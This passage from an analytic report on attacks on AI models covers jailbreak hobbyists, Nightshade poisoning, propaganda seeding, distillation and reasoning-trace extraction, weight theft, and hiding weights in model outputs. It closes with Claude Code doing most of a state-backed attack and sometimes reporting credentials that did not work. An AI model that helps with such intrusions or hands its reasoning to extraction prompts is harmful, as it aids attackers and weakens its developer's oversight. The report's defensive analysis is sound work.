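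It is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the model. The healthcare victim may have cared far more about its drug research, which competitors could read directly. The media company's prompts and code might have been worth more to a rival than the model's weights, since the rival could use a newer model instead. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral AI's source code, which is the only price on record from a similar demand and is low for one of Europe's best-known AI companies.

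This kind of extortion also differs from the older kind, in which criminals lock a victim's files. A company with good backups can restore locked files without paying, but backups can't prevent criminals from publishing a stolen model. The victim still has a working copy of the model, so paying buys only a promise of silence that the victim can't verify. If the model has memorised patient records or customers' data, publication could expose those as well. A threat model should therefore count a proprietary model among the assets worth stealing even when no competitor would use it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that victims included pharmaceutical and entertainment companies, which few people would think of as AI developers.

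### Curiosity and status

People began trying to get chatbots to break their own rules almost as soon as the public could use them. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports interviews with 28 people who did this, some professionally and many as a hobby. Their main motives were curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm that the models might do. The paper sorts their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, most of which require only typing. A typical one is to present a forbidden request as part of a story or a role-play.

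The activity depends heavily on people posting prompts that work and others improving them. A good discovery earns recognition, which is presumably part of the appeal. The study describes the activity as non-malicious, but people with criminal aims are unlikely to agree to an interview. The study is therefore better evidence about hobbyists than about everyone who uses their prompts.

Hobbyists don't fit the cost-benefit rule well. C is mostly time they enjoy spending, so a model that is harder to attack can be more attractive to them. They rarely profit from its output. The damage comes later, when they publish a prompt that saves effort for a fraudster who would never have found it alone. An owner who plans only for fraudsters of ordinary skill will underestimate them, because they can borrow from more talented and patient people.

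Pranks can also do damage directly. Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The users made no money from it, but Microsoft had to apologise publicly.

### Artists who poison their own pictures

Companies have trained image generators on billions of pictures from the web, usually without asking the artists. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024), at the University of Chicago, built *Nightshade*, a poisoning attack, to help artists make this costly. Here the "attacker" owns the data, and the model's developer takes it without permission.

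An artist who has painted a dog runs the picture through Nightshade before posting it. The program looks for a small change δ to the picture x that makes a model's image encoder F, the part that turns a picture into numbers, respond as if to a picture of something else, such as a cat, x_a:

minimise the distance between F(x + δ) and F(x_a), while keeping δ too small for people to notice.

Anyone who checks the picture against its caption still sees a dog. A model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. The researchers found that fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. A training set may contain billions of pictures, but relatively few show any one subject, and the poison only has to outweigh those. The damage also spread to related words, such as "puppy".

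The researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that paying artists becomes cheaper. That would raise C for the developer. The artists gain nothing from a broken image generator in itself, and a developer who respects their wishes suffers no harm.

Artists downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024. The downloads reflect how angry artists were, but they don't measure damage to commercial models, and the published results come from models that the researchers poisoned themselves. Developers can also counter Nightshade with a filter such as *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025), which recognised treated pictures 99.98 percent of the time and could remove most of the protection. Running such a filter adds computing costs, but these are unlikely to exceed the cost of licensing billions of pictures.

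### Propaganda written for machines

Political operators want a model to repeat their claims to other people. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a set of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, so the group suggested that they were meant to be collected as training text for language models.

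Tests of the effect have produced different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5 percent of answers. The chatbots referred to the network's sites in 8 percent of answers, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

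The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard picked claims that the network was known to push, and phrased some of them as leading questions or requests to write an article. Alyukov and colleagues found that models referred to the network mainly on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. A propagandist could exploit this by writing about subjects nobody else covers, but that is a much smaller success than changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine.

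The network also probably did not need to reach the training data. A chatbot that searches the web may find one of the network's pages while answering a question and repeat its content, even though the model's weights have not changed. The developer can fix that quickly by blocking the sites, whereas poisoned weights might need retraining. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to ask the same model the same questions with web search turned off. Until somebody does this on a large scale, the evidence that propaganda has altered a major model's training is weak. The operators may not care which route works. Republishing an article by machine costs them almost nothing, so even a very small chance of influencing a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could be worth it.

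## Why do rival companies copy models through paid access?

Resellers of stolen keys sell a model's answers to anyone who will pay. A rival AI company can get more from the same answers by training its own model on them. In 2026 American AI companies, and then three US government agencies, accused Chinese competitors of using millions of queries to distill American models without permission. Chinese officials reject the accusations. The published evidence supports some of them much better than others.

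### What a copier saves

A company that wants its model to write better code needs thousands of hard programming problems with good solutions. Suppose a skilled programmer charges $100 per solution, while a leading model uses 10,000 tokens per solution at $10 per million tokens, which comes to 10 cents. Ten thousand solutions would cost $1 million from programmers or $1,000 from the model.

The copier also saves computing power, because the teacher's owner runs the machines that produce the answers. This matters most to companies that cannot buy enough chips, such as Chinese developers under US export controls. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, and NDTV reported the findings in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.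 The team pays for an answer once and can train on it as often as it likes. Copying also saves some research, since the student model can learn a skill that its developers have not worked out how to teach.

Stealing the weights would give a rival the whole model, but the rival would have to break into a well-guarded company to get them. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out in February 2026 that anyone who wants only some of a model's abilities no longer needs to break in, because companies sell their models as a service. This also applies to small specialised models, such as Google's example of a model tuned for financial analysis, which a competitor could query to build a similar product.

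Distillation is an easy decision under the rule that p·G must exceed C + q·L. C is mostly query fees, and L is usually the loss of some accounts. G can be large because a leading training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Even a slight improvement in the copier's model could repay a few million dollars in fees.

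### How answers become training data

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the student model learns to reproduce the teacher model's answers word by word. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. They described the work openly in a November 2024 paper.

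A copier can also use the teacher to grade the student's work. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it did before being rewritten in another language. Suppose the student writes eight versions and the teacher gives two of them high marks. Training then makes the student more likely to produce versions like those two, although the teacher never wrote a solution. CNAS adds that copiers can have a teacher remove errors and duplicates from data they already own.

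Rival companies most want the reasoning trace, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Suppose a shop takes 25 percent off an $80 coat and then adds 10 percent tax, so the customer pays $66. A student model that trains on "$66" alone gets the result but not the method. A trace would show $60 after the discount and $66 after the tax, and the student could learn to apply those steps to other prices. Traces for harder problems also include wrong turns and corrections, which rarely appear in finished answers.

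How much full answers add is less certain. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, student models trained on full answers did almost no better than those trained on short ones, but the full answers were fairly ordinary explanations rather than millions of long traces.

Providers hide their models' reasoning traces because they expect rivals to want them. Google usually shows users only a summary of Gemini's reasoning. In one campaign, attackers told Gemini to write its "thinking content" in the same language as the user's question, apparently to make it print the full trace. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how attackers gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it. Claude's response may not have matched any hidden trace, but it was still step-by-step text that a student model could learn from.

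### What the American companies reported

| Reported by | Date in 2026 | Alleged copier | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | February | Not named | One campaign of over 100,000 prompts |
| Anthropic | February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic | February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic | June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges |
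| Google | September | Not named | Some campaigns of over 100 million prompts |

In its February account, Google attributes extraction attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, without singling out China. It reports no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state-backed groups it tracks. Google detected the campaign of 100,000 prompts as it happened and says it protected the traces.

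By September such campaigns had become routine, according to Mitchell, and they also targeted Gemini's image, audio and video features. Some copiers used stolen credentials, so the victims of LLMjacking may have been paying for a rival's training data. The largest campaigns in September were a thousand times the size of the one in February, but this difference doesn't show how fast the practice grew, because Google had presented the February campaign as a case study of a technique.

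Anthropic's three February cases involved about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The fourth involved almost 25,000 between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Accounts in the fourth case averaged about 1,150 exchanges each over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer could easily send that many, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign.

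Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the copiers used proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' queries with unrelated customers' queries. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other firms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

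If Anthropic describes it accurately, this is good evidence of who sent the queries, but weaker evidence of what they did with the answers. The strongest evidence of copying is the DeepSeek prompts, which asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, as a copier would in reinforcement learning. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the queries with the company's product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Programmers who only used Claude for their work might have switched just as fast. US agencies later reported that MiniMax did use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software. Some of the 13 million exchanges may therefore have been ordinary work, which would break Anthropic's regional restrictions but would not be an attempt to copy the model.

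OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a February memo that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid the source, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI had been banning accounts it suspected of distillation since early 2025, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The memo suggests that the bans had not ended the practice, as Taipei Times (2026) reported.

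### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy.

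Much of the alleged copying relied on resold access. The agencies describe "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions that companies bought in bulk and shared among developers. When a provider blocked one route, software automatically sent the requests through another. Many other people use the same market, so a query from a transfer station is weak evidence of distillation. Lawfare describes resellers who supply foreign phone numbers and fake identity documents to Chinese customers of all kinds, and even travel to low-income countries to recruit people for in-person checks.

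The accusation against DeepSeek has a problem with its dates. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models". DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025.

| Model on the agencies' list | First available |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 |
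| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Eight of the 12 models on the list did not exist when R1 came out. Two others, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names that OpenAI used. The first probably refers to GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini, and the second to GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025. The list omits OpenAI's o1, which was then the best-known reasoning model and an obvious target for anyone building R1.

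DeepSeek kept updating both models under similar names. It released a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 later that year, so the agencies may have meant every version of each. Outputs from Claude 3.7 could have gone into the new R1, and outputs from GPT-5 into V3.2. But the agencies date this copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, so at least one entry or date must be wrong. The list looks more like a record of every American model DeepSeek queried than an account of how it trained R1.

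DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o in time, so the error doesn't clear the company. Nine days after R1 came out, the White House's AI adviser accused DeepSeek of using OpenAI's models, as Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*. But the error does weaken one of the advisory's main claims, that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, and at most three of the 12 listed models were available by then.

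The dates are more plausible for Moonshot. The agencies say it used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions a restriction on Fable 5 on 12 June, so the model was available at least 34 days before Kimi K3's release. That is enough time for fine-tuning, but perhaps not for much else. Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which can be queried without a fake account because OpenAI makes its weights freely available.

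The advisory gives model names, approximate dates and the skills allegedly copied for each company, but no query logs, account records or samples of copied text. The only footnote in the DeepSeek section cites DeepSeek's own report. The agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish. They may also have relied on evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic, which strongly championed the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). It's hard to treat the advisory as independent confirmation without knowing where its evidence came from.

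### A standard technique and a broken contract

None of the six companies immediately responded to the advisory, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). But a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to its own technology.

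China's commerce ministry had given a fuller answer in July, when US officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it argued that the accusations lack evidence and legal backing, and that many American companies distil Chinese models themselves, though it named none. It also cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a sign that Chinese firms do their own work, but quick copying could equally explain that interval.

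Officials were more flexible in private. Reuters learned that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

Distillation is a standard technique. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same. American companies have also trained on each other's outputs. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train models at xAI. In July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, that urged policymakers not to confuse distillation with unauthorised data collection. The signers have a stake, since Nvidia sells chips to model developers of every kind and Hugging Face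 hosts the open models that many of them publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have a stake too, since they would gain from restrictions on cheaper rivals.

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. A copier who violates these terms breaches a contract. The contract is hard to enforce when a reseller opened the accounts under false names, because the provider must first prove who was behind them. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies have chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that US export controls do not cover distillation.

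A bill to punish unauthorised copying passed a House committee unanimously in April 2026. If it became law, a company caught copying could face sanctions as well as lose its accounts. Some Chinese developers already seem worried. According to Reuters, they have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its outputs begins.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying?

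A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The agencies infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is central, and CNAS makes a similar argument. It cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February cases contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for R1's supervised fine-tuning, and says the copied text would be orders of magnitude larger even if split three ways.

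The three companies took unequal shares. Lambert's estimate works out to 9,375 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges contained 1.4 to 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning set, while MiniMax's 13 million contained 122 to 325 billion. The argument from scale is therefore much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek, at least for data taken from Claude.

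CNAS also argues that these firms would be making a remarkable mistake by distilling on this scale if it didn't work. That is probably true, but it doesn't show how well distillation works. At $10 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would have cost $1.5 million to $4 million. A company with a training budget in the hundreds of millions would spend that much even for a small gain.

A proper test of how much copying helps would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' starting models nor their data, and CNAS notes that a full-scale test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing the models' strengths doesn't resolve the question either, because Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, which may be because coding is easier to copy or because Chinese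 companies concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

Copying also has limits. It does not reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and training the student model still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers who used o1 warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for someone else to make the next breakthrough.

### Defences that honest customers pay for

A copier's individual queries look innocent, so providers also look for linked accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns and at coordinated times. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists other signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use with no idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately. A software company that runs coding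 agents overnight would show some of the same signs.

Even an accurate test for copiers can flag mostly honest customers. If a service has 10 million accounts and copiers control 25,000 of them, a test that catches 90 percent of the copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will flag 22,500 copiers' accounts and 99,750 honest ones. About four in five flagged accounts would be honest. If the test wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of honest accounts, they would still make up nearly a third of those flagged.

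Banning accounts raises a copier's costs only slightly. If a false account costs $20 to set up and lasts for 1,150 exchanges, as Alibaba's allegedly did on average, it adds less than 2 cents to each exchange. At the rate above, the tokens for each exchange would cost 9 to 25 cents. Banning accounts twice as fast would add only about another 2 cents. Stricter identity checks make each account more expensive, but they also deter honest customers. Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and easy access in testimony to the US Senate. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers abused those routes most often.

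Providers can instead reduce G by making their answers less useful for training. Google summarises reasoning traces for everyone, which protects the traces without Google having to identify the copiers, but also prevents honest users from checking how Gemini reached an answer. For suspected copiers, the agencies suggest limiting the depth of reasoning, varying the style, or reaching the same correct answer by different routes. They also suggest switching suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A customer wrongly switched this way pays full price for worse work and may never find out why, whereas a customer who is wrongly banned can at least complain. The agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, because they might otherwise publish results for the wrong model.

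Copiers can also try to detect when a provider has tampered with its answers. The agencies describe systems that check the quality of incoming answers for this purpose. A copier could send problems with known solutions through several accounts and drop any account that received poor answers. The provider would then have to make answers less useful for training without making them noticeably worse to read.

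A copier can also split a campaign among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the agencies want more sharing, including of internet addresses, query volumes and timing. Customers' privacy limits this sharing. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or answers with the companies that make the models. A hospital may have chosen Amazon for that reason. CNAS points out that the same promise may keep Anthropic from noticing when someone on Amazon's cloud is copying Claude. Amazon could look for the copying, but it has less reason to, because it earns money from selling access to many companies' models, including those of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

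## How far do states, insiders and AI tools raise the level of attack to plan for?

Unlike distillation, stealing the weights gives a thief the whole model. To prevent it, a developer has to plan for attackers who can get inside the company, including its own employees and foreign governments.

### A costly asset that fits in a file

Thieves would want a model's weights because these combine everything the developer spent on data, research and computing, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by the research organisation RAND (2024). Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, yet each model is a file that can be copied. At 10 gigabits a second, a common speed inside a data centre, copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes. RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, so $78 million would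 pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture (its structure before training), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

A developer can't supervise a stolen copy of its model. When it hosts the model itself, it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts. A thief can retrain the copy to stop refusing, and nobody else sees the prompts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that thieves also lack the reputation and legal exposure that push companies to be careful. If the model could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, its theft would endanger people with no stake in the company.

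Weights are still easier to guard than some other assets, such as training methods. Weight files are large, and most employees need to run the model but not read the file, whereas an employee may be able to explain a new training method in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with a year's worth of improvements could therefore train an equally good model with about a third of the computing. The thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, so stolen methods are most useful to a state or company that already trains its own models.

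### Five classes of attacker

RAND's framework sorts attacks by the resources behind them. Each class covers operations up to roughly the size shown.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some training | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Independent hacker |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal group, or an insider |
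| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A leading state, for its top priorities |

An insider usually has far less money than a criminal group but already has access that the group would have to gain. RAND puts the two in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment.

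The same state can mount attacks of very different sizes. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At $10 million each, 100 of them would cost as much as one OC5 operation. A developer therefore has to judge both whether a government would attack it and how high a priority the attack would be.

The spammer's arithmetic also gives a rough estimate of how much a state would spend on an attack. Suppose a state wants a model only to save the $200 million it would cost to train one. Ignoring the risk of punishment, a $10 million operation is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 percent chance of success. A $1 billion operation would lose money even if it were certain to work, so a government would spend that much only for something worth more than the training cost, such as a military advantage. But RAND warns that the full cost of an attack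 overstates what a state pays for one more, because it has already paid for tools and staff it can use again.

### What separates SL3 from SL5

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the five classes. A system at SL3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 attacks. For SL5, RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 attacks.

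SL3 is meant to stop a dishonest employee or a criminal group. Only a few people are allowed to access the weights, through software that lets them use the model without copying it. The developer monitors its suppliers and pays outside experts to attack its systems, including by posing as insiders. At SL4, the developer stops trusting ordinary software at the most critical points, because states may know of many flaws that the software's makers have not found. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The security team gets the authority to prioritize preventing leaks over the company's other goals.

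At SL5, copies of the weights that aren't used to serve customers stay on a network with no outside connection. Someone supervises everyone who enters, and the hardware and software come from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for equipment that might leak information through radio signals.

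The number of independent layers of protection also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has the same chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating them all is that chance raised to the power of the number of layers. The probabilities here are invented.

| Layers | Attacker who beats each layer 30% of the time | Attacker who beats each layer 70% of the time |
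|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 49% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 6% |

Two layers are a serious obstacle for the weaker attacker, but the stronger one gets through about half the time. Even against eight layers, the stronger attacker would have about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten separate attempts. Multiplying the odds for each layer assumes that the layers fail independently. If one administrator controls four of them, bribing that person defeats all four, and a forgotten copy of the weights on another server may have no layers protecting it.

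A thief could also steal a model's weights through the answers a service sends its customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Where two words would fit equally well, the attacker could use one to stand for a 0 and the other for a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer would collect the answers and decode them.

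One defence against hiding stolen data in a model's responses is to run the same prompts on a separate, trusted machine with the same random choices. An honest server should produce nearly the same words, so an attacker can change few of them without getting caught. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5 percent of the traffic could still carry hidden data. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model from a busy service would take an estimated 200 days or more instead of about one, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. The defence doesn't slow down a thief who can carry the model out of the building on a disk.

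### Where developers stand

In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet reach SL5, because some necessary equipment did not exist and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company had reached even SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted, however, that developers' actual levels are not public, and said that some weights still sat on researchers' own computers and laptops. A developer that allows this would not meet SL2, which permits weights only on servers.

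Bengio and colleagues found that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Data centres may also be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Better protection for buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years, so developers can't wait for proof of a state attack before starting.

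Many developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage severe risks, including theft of model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent.

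These scores measure what a company has promised about all of its risk management, of which security is only one part. A developer could guard its weights well but write a vague framework, or the reverse. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. That is small compared with the cost of a leading model, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for SL4.

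### The Google engineer

An employee committed the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the supercomputers that train its models. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded confidential files to a personal account on Google's cloud. Prosecutors at first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and the evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 pages. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

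Ding took knowledge of how to build and run the machines, not a model's weights. That knowledge was useful only to someone who could afford to build similar machines, which Ding intended to do. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a line about Google's computing platform from a document of the company he founded in China: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make it seem that he was at the office.

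A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. He applied to a government-backed talent programme, but only in late 2023, after the uploads. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, and he is appealing his conviction.

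In the formula p·G > C + q·L, an insider's C is close to zero because the employer has already provided access. L was also modest here compared with what a successful company could have earned. Stricter punishment might deter some employees, but a developer has more control over p. SL3 includes a programme for spotting insiders, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would add software that blocks confidential files from leaving the network. A terabyte of weights should be much easier for such software to detect than a few thousand pages of documents.

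The case also shows why a threat model shouldn't treat employees and states as entirely separate. A government can recruit or threaten an employee, or benefit from one who acts alone. The defender may never learn which happened. In this case, a court with months of evidence could not establish a link to the state.

### What the lack of known thefts tells us

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025. RAND says that at least one leading model, and arguably two, leaked, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model that became public in January 2024. Both can be true if a leak by someone with legitimate access doesn't count as theft. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers before it appeared online, so nobody had to break into Meta. The result for the owner was much the same as theft, since neither company could take the copies back.

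Attackers have broken into AI companies, but no one has reported that they took a leading model. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems, and TeamPCP reached two OpenAI employees' computers in May 2026. Google reported no direct attacks on leading models by state-backed groups in 2025. This is useful evidence because the company watches many such groups, but it covers only the ones Google knows about. It also doesn't rule out indirect attacks, such as reading an AI researcher's email.

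Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* describes a similar campaign against universities and other research institutions. A group that Google calls UNC6508, active between September 2023 and November 2025, broke into servers running REDCap, a program for surveys and databases, and stole login credentials. It then set up the victims' systems to forward any email containing one of nearly 150 search terms to a Gmail account. The group wanted information on artificial intelligence, along with military strategy, drones and medical research. It spent more than a year inside the victims' systems before anyone noticed. The Chinese government regularly denies carrying out such hacking.

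The victims were academic, medical and military institutions, not developers of leading models. The method would also work well against a developer's research, because emails can easily carry the idea behind a new training method, even though they are too small to carry a large model's weights.

The less likely a theft is to become public, the less the lack of known thefts should reassure a developer. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone has stolen a leading model. If 90 percent of such thefts came to light, hearing of none would lower that chance to about 9 percent. If only 20 percent did, it would fall only to about 44 percent. Thefts by criminals are more likely to surface than thefts by states, because criminals usually have to contact someone to get paid, while a state can use a stolen model quietly for years.

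RAND's interviewees from national security agencies said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this, and people in such jobs may have reasons to stress the threat. But UNC6508 shows that a campaign using fairly ordinary methods can go unnoticed for a long time. The public record therefore supports planning for insiders and criminals now, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a state already has a leading model's weights.

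### What AI tools add to a small group

OC3 and OC4 differ partly in how many staff they have, and AI tools narrow that gap by doing work that once needed more people. In February 2026 Google described how state-backed groups were using Gemini, and The Hacker News' *Google Reports State-Backed Hackers Using Gemini AI for Recon and Attack Support* (2026) lists several cases. A Chinese group used it to automate the analysis of software flaws and plan tests, while an Iranian group used it to develop programs and invent personas to win targets' trust. A North Korean group known for fake job offers used it to look up technical roles and salaries at security and defence companies. Gemini did much of the work for which these groups would otherwise have had to hire a competent assistant.

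In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. At that share, ten people can do as much as 50 to 100 could without AI. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, though, and Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work.

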